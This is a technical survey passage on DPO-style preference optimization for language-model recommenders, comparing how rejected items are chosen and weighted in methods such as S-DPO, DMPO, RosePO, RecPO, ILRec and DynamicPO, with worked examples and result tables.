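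*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a squeezing effect from earlier research, in which most of the lost probability goes to the answer that was already most likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports the same pattern in a model with 410 million parameters. In a recommender, the most likely answer could be a good suggestion or simply a popular item.

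### Rising rewards in a recommender

A simple check is whether the chosen item's implicit reward is above zero, since a negative value means the item has become less likely than it was under the reference model. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compared 16 DPO configurations for agents that handle customer requests and found that the sign of this reward was a better guide to which model to keep than the margin or the accuracy on pairs.

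Chen and colleagues report that, on the LastFM music data, the implicit reward of chosen items rose throughout training with their multi-item loss, S-DPO, and rose more steadily than with ordinary DPO. They suggest that S-DPO could reduce the fall in probability seen elsewhere.

Their setup made a fall in the chosen artist's probability less likely, though. The rejected artists were picked at random, so most were probably quite different from the chosen one, and Razin and colleagues found that the chosen answer gains probability when the two answers are dissimilar. The prompt also listed the candidates, and the SFT model had already learned to pick from that list, so probability taken from a rejected artist would mostly go to the remaining candidates, including the right one. The result is good evidence of what happens with random negatives and short lists, but not of what happens when a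 model has to distinguish between similar items in a full catalogue.

### Penalizing individual tokens

Li and colleagues avoid comparing whole titles. Their method, ILRec, is the change to SFT mentioned earlier. It uses the model's intermediate layers to find strong wrong tokens and penalizes them more heavily. It has no separate DPO stage, no reference model and no rejected titles.

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and normally only the last produces a prediction. ILRec adds prediction layers so that the three layers before the last also give a logit for every token, and averages these logits. It then selects each wrong token whose probability is at least α times that of the right token. For example, if α = 0.8 and the right token has a probability of 0.30, ILRec selects every wrong token with a probability of at least 0.24. Because these layers change during training, the selected tokens reflect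 the model's current mistakes.

The modified loss at one step is

L = −ln( exp(z(y)) / Σ exp( z(v) · (1 + b · w(v)) ) )

Here z(v) is the final layer's logit for token v, y is the correct token, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The weights w(v) of the selected tokens add up to 1, and more probable tokens get larger weights. All other tokens have a weight of zero. The constant b sets the strength of the penalty.

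Suppose the right token and one selected wrong token both have a logit of 5, and all other tokens are negligible. The ordinary loss is 0.69. With b = 0.1, the wrong token counts as if its logit were 5.5, which raises the loss to 0.97 and the downward push on that token from 0.50 to 0.68. (This relies on strong wrong tokens having positive logits. Multiplying −5 by 1.1 gives −5.5, which would weaken the penalty.)

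Since every position has its own loss, "Batman" competes with other first words even if the strongest rival film is also a Batman film. The model can still learn from later tokens when the first token is well separated, and lowering the correct token's probability always raises the loss. However, penalizing a first token also lowers the probability of every title that begins with it, including titles the user might like.

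Two further terms support the penalty. The first is distillation, which trains the intermediate layers to match the final layer's predictions by minimizing the KL divergence between them. Without it, the intermediate layers' mistakes early in training might be too crude to be useful.

The second is a correction for false negatives that uses SASRec, a conventional recommender that learns from sequences of items. For each selected token, ILRec adds up SASRec's probabilities for all items whose names continue with that token, then divides by the total for all items whose names begin with the tokens before it. If SASRec gives *Batman Begins* 0.03 and *Batman Returns* 0.02, and no other title starts with "Batman", the two second tokens score 0.6 and 0.4. A softmax turns these scores into target probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, and an additional loss trains the model towards them.

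These targets are always fairly even. With two tokens, the scores can differ by at most 1, so the lower target is never below about 0.27, even if SASRec gives that token a score of 0. The correct token gets the lower target if SASRec scores the other one higher. The term can therefore only serve as a mild correction, and Li and colleagues give it a weight of at most 0.1.

### What ILRec gains and why

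On the musical instruments data, Li and colleagues applied ILRec to BIGRec, which generates titles, and to LC-Rec, which generates semantic IDs. The table shows HR@10 over the full catalogue.

| Version | BIGRec | LC-Rec |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.1004 | 0.1062 |
| Full ILRec | 0.1091 | 0.1143 |
| Without the token penalty | 0.1068 | 0.1111 |
| Without distillation | 0.1051 | 0.1124 |
| Without the SASRec correction | 0.1078 | 0.1136 |
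| Without penalty or distillation | 0.0996 | 0.1067 |
| Penalty only, tokens from the final layer | 0.1029 | 0.1097 |
| Penalty only, tokens from intermediate layers | 0.1048 | 0.1118 |

ILRec raised HR@10 by 8.7% for BIGRec and 7.6% for LC-Rec, which is about 200 more hits among 24,773 users in each case. The DPO variants in the same tests changed the SFT results by less. Training ILRec took 4.2 hours, compared with 7.25 hours for SFT followed by S-DPO.

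Used alone, the penalty on wrong tokens gives about half of the full method's improvement for BIGRec and just over two thirds for LC-Rec. But removing it from the full method reduces the improvement by only a quarter for BIGRec and two fifths for LC-Rec, so distillation must do more than supply better wrong tokens. Training the intermediate layers to predict items directly may also improve the final layer, which builds on them.

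Wrong tokens taken from intermediate layers worked better than those from the final layer, but only if the intermediate layers were close to the final one. BIGRec's HR@10 fell to 0.1037 when layers 19 to 21 were used instead of layers 29 to 31.

These tests don't isolate the benefit of working with tokens. The S-DPO baseline used five random items per prompt as negatives, selected before training, while ILRec used difficult tokens that changed as the model learned. A direct test would compare whole-title negatives with token negatives of equal difficulty.

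The correction for false negatives depends on the quality of the conventional recommender. When matrix factorization trained with BPR replaced SASRec, HR@10 was 0.1068 for BIGRec and 0.1125 for LC-Rec, both lower than with no correction. Correction with Caser, an older neural network, also did worse than no correction for both models.

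## What the preference pairs record and leave out

A DPO recommender trains on preferences that users never stated. The chosen item in each pair is the one the log shows the user took next, but engineers have to supply the rejected item. Some draw it at random, some pick an item similar to the chosen one, and some use an item that a model wrongly recommended. In every case, the DPO loss treats the rejected item as one the user turned down.

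### Random items

Tan and colleagues note that DPO recommenders normally choose rejected items at random. This takes almost no work and rarely labels an item as rejected when the user would like it. If a user would enjoy 50 of the 10,000 films they haven't seen, only about one random pair in 200 contains such a false negative.

Random pairs also rarely contain a mistake for the model to correct. Suppose the model ranks the chosen film 100th out of 10,000. A randomly drawn rejected film will rank above it in about 1% of pairs. Once the chosen film rises to 11th, still outside the top ten, that share falls to about 0.1%. *DynamicPO* found a similar imbalance in real training, where more than nine in ten rejected items were already less probable than the chosen one.

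Every pair starts DPO with a weight of 0.5, so most of the early training widens gaps that already exist between preferred and rejected items. This can teach the model that a crime fan doesn't want cookery videos, but SFT has usually taught it that already.

### Items similar to the chosen one

A rejected item that is more similar to the chosen one makes the model learn what separates two plausible items. *POEM* (2026), a recommender that uses a different pairwise loss from DPO, finds such items in a graph that links items often appearing in the same users' histories. From the M items most similar to the chosen one, it rejects the one with the third-lowest similarity with a set probability, and otherwise rejects one at random. If M is 20, the first rule selects the 18th most similar item, so the method mostly avoids the closest matches.

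That caution makes sense, because someone who bought one running shoe may well have been happy with the next most similar one. Similar items also make the problems with item names worse. Their titles or codes are more likely to start the same way, and the shared part cancels out of the margin. Razin and colleagues also found that similar answers are the most likely to lower the probability of the chosen one.

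*RosePO* (Liao, He and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant that picks the rejected item by its similarity to the user's whole history. It turns each item's text into a vector, averages its cosine similarity to the items in the history, and rejects the item with the highest average in the catalogue. For example, *Waterloo Bridge* is rejected for a user who watched *The Bridges of Madison County*. This is meant to stop the model from recommending items only because their descriptions sound like those of items in the history.

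As intended, the trained model picked the right item more often than the SFT model did when the candidate lists contained items similar to those in the user's history. On ordinary lists with random competitors, its accuracy fell on one of three datasets. Liao and colleagues suggest that the training weakened the model's use of similarity, which is a crude but often correct guide to taste.

### Items that an earlier model preferred

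Engineers can also use the SFT model's own errors as rejected items. RosePO's main version finds the candidates to which the SFT model gave a higher probability than the user's actual choice, and rejects one of them at random. If there are none, it rejects a random item instead. The candidates come from the short list in the prompt, so even the hard rejected items are only the best of a small group. Gao and colleagues' SPRec also takes rejected items from the model's own output, mainly to reduce its bias toward popular items.

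These pairs contain real ranking errors at the start of training, but they go out of date. Suppose the SFT model ranks film B above the chosen film A, and the stored pair is A against B. After some training, A ranks above B. Meanwhile, film C may have gained some of the probability that B lost and now rank above A, but no stored pair includes C. Li and colleagues criticize most existing methods for this problem, because they collect rejected items from an older model before training begins. They argue that these items gradually stop being difficult for the current model.

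A second difficulty is that DPO is slow to correct pairs that the frozen reference ranks in the wrong order, and the SFT model's errors are by definition such pairs. On-policy sampling, which draws new rejected items from the model as it trains, would keep the pairs current but would not remove this effect of the reference.

### Why likely items are risky to reject

The items a good model ranks highest are the ones the user is most likely to enjoy. If the log contains no click on such an item, the user may simply never have come across it. Suppose that a user clicks on every item that they both see and like, and on nothing else. Let q be the chance that they would like an item and e the chance that they saw it. By Bayes' rule, the chance that they would like an item they did not click is

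P(like | no click) = q(1 − e) / (1 − qe)

| Chance of liking the item before considering clicks | Seen with 1% probability | Seen with 50% probability | Seen with 90% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 43% | 13% |
| 10% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Most items in a large catalogue fall in the 1% column, where a missing click gives us almost no information. A random rejected item is probably in the bottom row, and a hard one is probably in the top row. Choosing harder items therefore raises both the share of useful comparisons and the share of wrong labels.

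A service that records what it displayed could limit the rejected items to those the user saw and skipped. Public datasets such as MovieLens and Goodreads record what people rated or read, but not what they passed over. *Evidence Before Sampling* (2026) selects rejected items using rules learned from a customer log. It warns that the method's output does not reveal a customer's unobserved dislike and may reflect which products the shop chose to show.

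When the "rejected" label is wrong, DPO still correctly raises the chosen item, but it also lowers an item that belongs near the top of the list. If few similar users chose the lowered item, little in the training data counteracts the error.

One way to reduce the damage is to filter the rejected items beforehand. *Dual-Tree LLM-Enhanced Negative Sampling for Implicit Collaborative Filtering* (2026) uses a language model to identify likely false negatives among unobserved items. The language model found substantially more of the simulated false negatives than fixed rules, a nearest-neighbour method or a conventional classifier. Its precision is harder to establish because the randomly sampled items used as true negatives may include false negatives.

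### RoDPO: a random choice from the top 50

*Aligning Multimodal Sequential Recommendations via Robust Direct Preference Optimization with Sparse MoE* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes RoDPO, a compromise between random and hard rejected items. At each training step, RoDPO ranks the whole catalogue with the current model, leaves out the chosen item, and draws the rejected item at random from the top K. With K = 50 and the 11,924 products in the paper's toys dataset, it samples from the top 0.4%. The pool changes as the model does, so the rejected items don't go out of date.

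The recommender in these tests is a small conventional network with 1.6 million parameters. It combines product identifiers, descriptions and images, and gives each product a single score. Huang and colleagues first trained it for 15 epochs to predict the next product. They then froze a copy as the reference and kept training the original on the sum of the prediction loss and a weighted DPO loss with β = 1. The table shows results for toys. MRR@5 is the average of 1 divided by the right item's rank, or zero if the item ranks below fifth.

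| Rejected item | NDCG@5 | MRR@5 |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 0.0495 | 0.0430 |
| Random | 0.0491 | 0.0437 |
| Highest-ranked | 0.0497 | 0.0438 |
| Random from the top 50 | 0.0521 | 0.0463 |

DPO with random rejected items made almost no difference. Sampling the rejected items from the top 50 raised NDCG@5 by about 5%. The full system beat the strongest competing method by 5.6% on beauty products and 1.9% on home and kitchen products. Some of this improvement comes from an extra network layer, though the system still reached 0.0516 on toys without it.

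Huang and colleagues attribute the gain to penalizing the same false negative less often. Suppose the unseen toy ranked highest for a user is one they would love. Always rejecting the top item penalizes that toy repeatedly until its rank drops, while RoDPO selects it only once in 50 draws on average. In their tests of K, 50 also did better than 10, 20 or 100.

The results don't fully support this explanation. If false negatives did severe harm, always rejecting the top item should have made the model worse than no DPO at all, but it did slightly better. The prediction loss may have limited the damage by continuing to raise each user's actual choices. Drawing from 50 items may also help by giving the model more varied competitors. Testing the explanation directly would require knowing which of the rejected toys users would have liked.

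Huang and colleagues give the example of a user who had bought an Iron Man figure and a toy called Cyber Hoop, and next bought a flying toy. The baseline recommended a Spider-Man figure, which the paper calls a misleading match that RoDPO successfully suppresses. But it is hard to know from these purchases whether the user would have been glad to see the Spider-Man figure as well.

Using this method in a language model would be harder. The small network scores all products at once, so finding the top 50 adds almost nothing to training time. A language model that writes titles would need a beam search for every history, and its updates would also affect other titles that share the same tokens.

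### RosePO: weaker labels for doubtful pairs

RosePO keeps the hard rejected items but reduces the confidence of the label. It uses SASRec, the conventional recommender that also appears in ILRec, to estimate how likely the user was to prefer the rejected item. If SASRec gives the chosen item a score of s_w and the rejected item a score of s_l, the uncertainty is

ε = exp(s_l) / ( exp(s_w) + exp(s_l) )

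and the loss for the pair is

L = −(1 − ε) ln σ(m) − ε ln σ(−m)

The first term is the DPO loss, and the second is the same loss with the two items swapped. Their sum is lowest when σ(m) = 1 − ε, so m = s_w − s_l. Each pair therefore has its own finite target margin, the difference between SASRec's scores for the two items. If SASRec scores the rejected item higher, the target is negative and training starts by lowering the margin, whereas DPO would raise it.

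Suppose a fan of romantic films chose *The Bridges of Madison County*. SASRec gives it a probability of 0.30, *Before Sunrise* 0.25 and *Toy Story* 0.01.

| Rejected film | Uncertainty ε | Target margin | Weight at the start | DPO weight at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Before Sunrise* | 0.488 | 0.05 | 0.012 | 0.5 |
| *Toy Story* | 0.428 | 0.29 | 0.072 | 0.5 |

The pair with *Toy Story* gets about six times the weight of the other pair, as intended, but both get far less than in DPO. If the scores are probabilities, as Liao and colleagues describe them, they differ by at most 1, so the uncertainty never falls below 0.27. RosePO would then train much more gently than DPO on every pair, including those with a clear answer.

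The table shows HR@1, averaged over five runs, for Llama 3 8B trained on three datasets and tested on short lists with random competitors.

| Training | MovieLens | Goodreads | Steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.4674 | 0.5165 | 0.5105 |
| DPO | 0.4484 | 0.5092 | 0.4669 |
| DPO with one fixed uncertainty | 0.4821 | 0.5131 | 0.4744 |
| DPO with an added SFT term | 0.5011 | 0.5344 | 0.5293 |
| RosePO | 0.5053 | 0.5398 | 0.5322 |

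Plain DPO made the SFT model worse on all three datasets, while RosePO improved it by 2 to 4 percentage points. This fits the idea that many hard rejected items are false negatives. But adding an SFT term to DPO gave nearly the same improvement without estimating which labels were doubtful. RosePO did better by less than one test case on MovieLens and by three or four on each of the other two datasets. An SFT term mainly keeps the chosen item's probability from falling, so a fall in that probability may explain DPO's poor results just as well as false negatives do.

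A second comparison kept the RosePO loss and changed the source of the rejected items.

| Rejected item | MovieLens | Goodreads | Steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.4632 | 0.5285 | 0.5283 |
| Most similar to the history | 0.4400 | 0.5314 | 0.5121 |
| Popular | 0.4758 | 0.5328 | 0.5261 |
| Ranked above the choice by the SFT model | 0.5053 | 0.5398 | 0.5322 |

The SFT model's own errors worked best as rejected items on every dataset. Their advantage over random items is large only on MovieLens, where it is 4 percentage points, or four of about 95 test cases. On Steam, with about 1,200 cases, it is 0.4 points. These tests use short lists of random competitors, so they may understate what a model learns from harder comparisons. On the full catalogue, RosePO raised the share of Steam users whose next game appeared in the top 20 from 12.8% to 15.4%, a bigger improvement than on the short lists.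 It also helped on the other two datasets, but only by about one test case on one and five on the other.

### Opposite rules for close competitors

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On Negative-aware Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, also use SASRec to judge rejected items. Their method, NAPO, builds on SimPO and adjusts the lead it requires of the chosen item. SASRec scores each rejected item's relevance to the user from −1 to 1, and NAPO converts this to a confidence that the item is a true negative:

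confidence = (1 − relevance) / 2

It then raises the required lead when a batch's average confidence is above its recent level, and lowers it when the average is below. The adjustment raised HR@1 from 0.7241 to 0.7458 on Goodreads and from 0.6797 to 0.6961 on LastFM. These versions also share rejected items between similar users. Without sharing, the adjustment added only about two correct answers on Goodreads.

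The whole batch shares one required lead, so a likely false negative among otherwise safe items gets the same large lead as the rest. RosePO avoids this by using a separate uncertainty for each pair.

DynamicPO takes the opposite approach to RosePO and NAPO. It lowers β for close competitors, while they aim to hold back when an item looks likely to appeal to the user. All three report improvements, so the results don't settle whether it is worse to leave hard comparisons unlearned or to learn them wrongly. The methods also measure closeness differently. DynamicPO uses only the language model's own probabilities, which can be high because the model is wrong. RosePO and NAPO use a second recommender, whose score is at least partly independent evidence that the user would like the item.

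### Ratings and timing

Even a correct label doesn't distinguish a film the user loved from one they thought was fine, an item they disliked from one they never saw, or a choice they made today from one they made months later. *What Makes LLMs Effective Sequential Recommenders?* (Ouyang, Wen et al., 2025) studies how much this missing information matters.

The first experiment used SFT and varied only the history in the prompt. Llama 3 8B was given either the full history or a filtered one without the items the user had rated poorly, and each version came with or without ratings ("Toy Story | Rating: 4"). On MovieLens and Amazon books, the full history with ratings gave the highest HR@1. Without ratings, the full history did worse than the filtered one, presumably because the model couldn't tell which items the user had disliked. Including disliked items therefore helped only when the ratings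 were shown. The experiment didn't test whether ratings also help in preference pairs.

To put them into the pairs, Ouyang and colleagues developed RecPO, which adds a required lead to S-DPO, Chen and colleagues' loss with several rejected items. For one rejected item, the loss is

L = −ln σ(m − γ), where γ = λ · φ(chosen) / φ(rejected) and φ = s / √Δ

Here s is the user's rating and Δ is the time between the prediction and the interaction with the item. A high rating and a short delay both raise φ. They set λ to 2. (The full loss in the paper has the opposite sign in front of γ, which would reduce the required lead. The version here follows the paper's definition of the preference probability.)

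Suppose we count time in interactions and the user gave the next film 5 stars, so its φ is 5. Another film, four interactions ahead and rated 4 stars, has φ = 4/2 = 2, so the required lead is 2 × 5/2 = 5. If the user had given that film 1 star, its φ would be 0.5 and the required lead would be 20.

The log records that the user watched the later film in this example and what they thought of it, so the film isn't a false negative in the usual sense. During training, half of the 20 candidates are items the user interacted with later, and the other half are random items they never interacted with. A pair can therefore teach the model that a user wanted one film now and another later. RecPO assigns a default score and delay to items without feedback, so it still can't distinguish an unseen item the user would love from one they would hate.

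Steam and LastFM have no ratings, so Ouyang and colleagues converted hours played on Steam and play counts on LastFM into scores from 1 to 5. A game in the top fifth by playing time scores 5. The table shows HR@1 for Llama 3 8B, with 19 random competing items per test case.

| Training | MovieLens | Amazon books | BeerAdvocate | Steam | LastFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.248 | 0.445 | 0.265 | 0.312 | 0.508 |
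| DPO | 0.281 | 0.505 | 0.441 | 0.334 | 0.572 |
| S-DPO | 0.290 | 0.507 | 0.470 | 0.359 | 0.572 |
| RecPO, ratings only | 0.334 | 0.566 | 0.614 | 0.420 | 0.654 |
| RecPO, ratings and timing | 0.345 | 0.580 | 0.577 | 0.467 | 0.683 |

RecPO outperformed S-DPO by 5 to 11 percentage points on every dataset. Ratings account for most of the gain in each case, although timing contributes over 40% of it on Steam. On BeerAdvocate, adding timing to ratings lowered accuracy but raised the share of valid answers from 94% to 99%.

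The comparison lacks an important control, so some of the improvement may come simply from giving all pairs more weight. With β = 1, a pair with a required lead of 5 starts training with a weight of 0.99, and a pair with a required lead of 20 starts with a weight of almost exactly 1. Both weights are about twice the starting weight in DPO. The first pair also keeps at least half of its maximum weight until the ratio between the two items' probabilities has changed by a factor of about 150.

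Other results support this. Two formulas that give smaller leads scored lower than the standard one, and raising λ increased accuracy but produced more invalid answers. Adding a constant lead of the same average size to S-DPO would show how much the ratings and timing themselves contribute. The closest test is SimPO, which had a constant lead of 2 but also had no reference model. It did better than S-DPO on some datasets and worse on others.

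Ouyang and colleagues also ran tests closer to the fine distinctions users care about. In one, the model had to pick the user's next item from candidates that included other items the user later rated highly. RecPO did this more reliably than SFT, but S-DPO did not consistently improve on SFT, despite its gains against random competitors. In another test, the user later rated their actual next item 1 or 2, and the model had to choose something else. RecPO avoided the disliked item most often. It was also better at naming the candidate that suited a user least, although it had not been trained to do this.

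### Pairs of written explanations

DPO can also compare two texts about a user. *Direct Preference Optimization for LLM-Enhanced Recommendation Systems* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2024) calls its version DPO4Rec. The language model reads a user's history and describes their taste, such as their favourite genres and directors. A text encoder converts the description into a vector, which a conventional recommender uses as an extra input when it ranks items.

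To build a preference pair, the language model writes ten descriptions of the same user. The recommender ranks items using each description, and its NDCG for that user becomes the description's score. The highest-scoring description is the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring is the rejected one. If the scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.82, the description that scored 0.82 would be chosen and the one that scored 0.61 would be rejected.

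These pairs are closer to the data for which Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO. The model wrote both answers and both received a score, so a missing click doesn't have to count as a rejection of the second answer. The score still depends on the labels in the data, though on MovieLens these are ratings, with 4 and 5 counted as positive. The answers are also long texts rather than short titles, and Sun and colleagues use a β of 0.01, in line with the low values that suit chat models.

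The table shows NDCG@5 for PRM, one of the three conventional recommenders tested. KAR is an earlier method that also adds a language model's descriptions but doesn't train that model with DPO.

| Method | MovieLens | Amazon books | Amazon beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM alone | 0.776 | 0.659 | 0.810 |
| PRM with KAR | 0.782 | 0.695 | 0.814 |
| PRM with DPO4Rec | 0.785 | 0.702 | 0.835 |

On books, KAR already achieved most of the improvement. The largest gain over KAR was on beauty products, but that dataset has only 991 users and 85 items. When Sun and colleagues removed parts of their system, leaving out the descriptions hurt performance much more than leaving out DPO. Repeating the whole procedure helped for two rounds, but performance dropped in the third, which they attribute to overfitting.

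The pairs record which description helped the recommender, but not whether it was true. In one sample, the language model wrote that a user clearly admired Martin Scorsese, then added that the list included none of his films and that someone of this age and academic background might appreciate him. If that guess happened to improve the ranking, DPO would train the model to make more guesses like it.

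## Comparing one chosen item with many rejected ones

A single rejected item gives a model little information about a catalogue of thousands, whichever rule engineers use to pick it. Suppose that 50 of the 4,606 artists in the LastFM dataset compete closely with the one a user chose. A random sample of 15 rejected artists would include at least one of these 50 about 15% of the time, compared with 1% for a single random artist.

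The simplest way to use 15 rejected items is to build 15 DPO pairs with the same chosen item. Several methods instead put all the rejected items into one loss. They differ mainly in how they weight the rejected items when lowering their probabilities.

### Averaging the rejected items

Let r(y) be the implicit reward of item y. Bai, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Finetuning Large Language Model for Personalized Ranking*, introduced direct multi-preference optimization (DMPO). It replaces the rejected item's reward with the average over k rejected items:

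L_DMPO = −ln σ(m), where m = r(y_w) − (1/k) Σ r(y_i)

As in DPO, the weight σ(−m) multiplies the whole update. The chosen item gets the full upward push, and each of the k rejected items gets 1/k of the downward push. The loss stays the same if one rejected item's reward rises by 1 and another's falls by 1, even if the first item is a close competitor and the second is irrelevant.

Bai and colleagues trained Llama 2 on only 100 examples per dataset. Their rejected items were ones the user had rated 3 or lower, so they didn't have to infer dislike from a missing click. The model's accuracy at telling liked from disliked items improved with more rejected items and levelled off between three and five. They didn't test more than five.

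### A softmax from a ranking model

Chen and colleagues derive their loss, S-DPO, from the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to whole rankings. Plackett–Luce builds a ranking from the top by picking an item with probability proportional to exp(r), removing it, and repeating with the remaining items. If exp(r) is 3 for film A, 2 for B and 1 for C, the ranking A, B, C has probability 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3, and A, C, B has probability 3/6 × 1/3 = 1/6.

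A click log contains no order among the rejected items, so Chen and colleagues add up the probabilities of all rankings that start with the chosen item. If the user chose A, the total is 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2, which is simply A's share of the sum, 3/6. The order of the other items always drops out in this way and leaves a softmax:

P(chosen item first) = exp(r(y_w)) / ( exp(r(y_w)) + Σ exp(r(y_i)) )

The unknown term β ln Z(x) cancels, as it does in DPO. The negative logarithm of this probability is the loss:

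L_S-DPO = ln( 1 + Σ exp( r(y_i) − r(y_w) ) )

With one rejected item, this is the DPO loss. Its gradient is

∇L_S-DPO = −β · q · [ ∇ ln π(y_w | x) − Σ aᵢ ∇ ln π(y_i | x) ]

Here q is the probability that the chosen item does not come first, and aᵢ = exp(r(y_i)) / Σ exp(r(y_j)) is the share of the downward push that rejected item i receives. A rejected item whose reward is 1 higher than another's receives about 2.7 times as large a share.

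### One hard item among ten

Suppose the chosen item has an implicit reward of 0, nine rejected items have −5, and one hard rejected item has +2. The average of the rejected rewards is −4.3, so DMPO's margin is 4.3 and its gradient weight is only 0.013. The hard item gets a tenth of that weight. The table compares DMPO with S-DPO and with the summed loss of ten separate DPO pairs.

| Training | Loss | Push up on the chosen item | Push down on the hard item | Push down on each easy item |
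|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMPO | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.0013 | 0.0013 |
| Ten DPO pairs | 2.19 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.0067 |
| S-DPO | 2.13 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.0008 |

DMPO has almost stopped learning from this example, even though one rejected item has a higher reward than the chosen one. S-DPO directs 99% of its downward push at that item. Training on ten separate pairs also pushes that item down strongly, because each pair has its own weight.

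If the hard item is a false negative, however, S-DPO's focus does more harm than DMPO's indifference.

Chen and colleagues describe hard items as those the model is more likely to recommend, but S-DPO weights rejected items by their implicit rewards, which measure how much each item's probability has changed since SFT. At the first step, every reward is 0, so each of ten rejected items gets a weight of 0.09, even one that the SFT model ranks far above the chosen item. The weights differ only later, when some items' probabilities have fallen less than others'.

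### Softmax or separate pairs

Chen and colleagues tested both approaches with three rejected items per history. The table shows HR@1 on lists of 21 candidates.

| Training | LastFM | MovieLens | Goodreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one rejected item | 0.6342 | 0.4947 | 0.6381 |
| DPO, three separate pairs | 0.6413 | 0.4947 | 0.6628 |
| S-DPO, three rejected items | 0.6477 | 0.5263 | 0.6661 |

On Goodreads, nearly all of the improvement came from using more rejected items, and the softmax added about two correct answers. On MovieLens, only the softmax helped, adding three correct answers in about 95 test cases. These small gains from the softmax fit the worked example, where separate pairs already give the hard rejected item most of the push.

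S-DPO's clearer advantage is that it requires less computation. Training on separate pairs means scoring the chosen title again for each rejected one, so 15 pairs require 30 title scores, compared with 16 for S-DPO. When Chen and colleagues increased the number of rejected items from 1 to 15 on LastFM, accuracy kept rising. They also tested three other language models on two datasets, where going from three to eight rejected items raised HR@1 in five of the six cases and left it unchanged in the other.

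### When more rejected items make the model worse

In the DynamicPO paper, however, Hu and colleagues found that adding rejected items can eventually hurt performance with the DMPO loss. They trained Llama 2 on LastFM with up to 19 rejected items per history. HR@1 rose from 0.622 with one rejected item to 0.633 with three, then fell to 0.585 with 15, although the training loss kept decreasing. They call this preference optimization collapse.

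They also tested MPPO, which Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *MPPO*, developed for chat models. MPPO has no reference model. Its reward for an answer is p, the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. The version that did best in Xie and colleagues' chat tests merges N rejected answers into one comparison:

L_MPPO = −ln σ( N · p_w − Σ pᵢ )

The table shows HR@1 for all three losses on LastFM.

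| Setting | DMPO | MPPO | S-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best result without DynamicPO | 0.633 (3 items) | 0.692 (5 items) | 0.675 (19 items) |
| 19 rejected items | 0.594 | 0.665 | 0.675 |
| 19 rejected items with DynamicPO | 0.685 | 0.701 | 0.684 |

MPPO declined later and less sharply than DMPO, while S-DPO improved up to the largest number of rejected items tested. With one rejected item, DMPO and S-DPO are both ordinary DPO, yet they scored 0.622 and 0.639, so the runs are somewhat noisy and differences of one or two percentage points may mean little. DMPO's fall of nearly five points is less likely to be noise.

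### Why averaging fails

Hu and colleagues attribute the collapse to the easy items, which far outnumber the hard ones after SFT and therefore dominate DMPO's average gradient.

This can't be the full explanation, because a random sample of 15 items contains the same proportion of hard items, on average, as a sample of three. But the number of rejected items does change how the loss weights them. Suppose one rejected item in ten is hard, with the same rewards as before. With one rejected item per history, a tenth of the pairs contain a hard item. Those pairs each have a weight of 0.88 and the others 0.007, so the hard items receive about 94% of the total downward push. If DMPO compares ten rejected items at once, they all share one weight, so the hard item receives 10% of the push.

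DMPO averages the easy items with the hard ones before computing the weight, so the number of easy items matters. S-DPO didn't decline because each easy item adds almost nothing to its sum.

MPPO falls in between. Its update to each rejected item is proportional to that item's p, so it hardly pushes items that are already very unlikely. But its margin is a sum that grows with N. Suppose the chosen item has p = 0.5, one hard rejected item has 0.7, and each other rejected item has 0.01. Going from three rejected items to 19 raises the margin from 0.78 to 8.62 and reduces the weight from 0.31 to 0.0002.

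### DynamicPO: keeping only close competitors

DynamicPO scores all the rejected items for a history but trains on only some of them. If any are more probable than the chosen item, it keeps only those. Otherwise, it uses k-means clustering to group the rejected items into three sets with similar log-probabilities and keeps the set with the highest values.

Suppose the chosen item has a log-probability of −2 and six rejected items have −2.4, −3.1, −6, −6.5, −11 and −12. None of the rejected items is above −2, so the method keeps the two at −2.4 and −3.1. If another rejected item had −1.5, the method would keep only that one. Unlike S-DPO's weights, this rule compares the probabilities that determine the final ranking, so it can find the SFT model's mistakes from the first step.

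The second part of DynamicPO gives each remaining item its own β:

β = β₀ · ( 1 + α · tanh( (δ_p − δ_n − γ) / (|δ_p| + |δ_n|) ) )

Here δ_p is the chosen item's log-probability minus the rejected item's, and δ_n is the rejected item's log-probability minus the average for the easy ones. Tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Hu and colleagues set β₀ to 1, α to 0.5 and γ to 6, which keeps β between 0.5 and 1.5. The two items kept in the example get β values of 0.53 and 0.54.

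With these settings, β exceeds 1 only if δ_p is larger than δ_n by more than 6, which should be rare among items selected for being close to the chosen one. The rule therefore mostly lowers β for all of them. Comparing it with a constant β of about 0.5 would test whether adjusting β for each item matters.

Hu and colleagues removed each part in turn, starting from DMPO with 15 rejected items. The table shows HR@1.

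| Version | LastFM | Goodreads | Steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMPO | 0.5848 | 0.5349 | 0.6383 |
| Full DynamicPO | 0.6661 | 0.6728 | 0.6990 |
| Without the first selection step | 0.6621 | 0.6644 | 0.6914 |
| Without the second selection step | 0.6549 | 0.6594 | 0.6830 |
| Without either selection step | 0.5884 | 0.5365 | 0.6383 |
| Without the β rule | 0.6593 | 0.6678 | 0.6913 |

Selection accounts for 87 to 96% of the improvement, and the β rule has almost no effect without it. A simpler selection rule, which always keeps the three most probable of the 15 items, works nearly as well, scoring 0.6492 on LastFM and 0.6645 on Goodreads. DynamicPO kept 3.4 items on average.

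Comparing DynamicPO with DMPO at 15 rejected items also favors DynamicPO, because DMPO does much better with three. In a rerun on newer hardware with 15 rejected items, DynamicPO raised HR@1 on LastFM from DMPO's 0.588 to 0.675, but DMPO reached 0.633 with three. So about half of the gain comes from undoing the damage the extra items caused.

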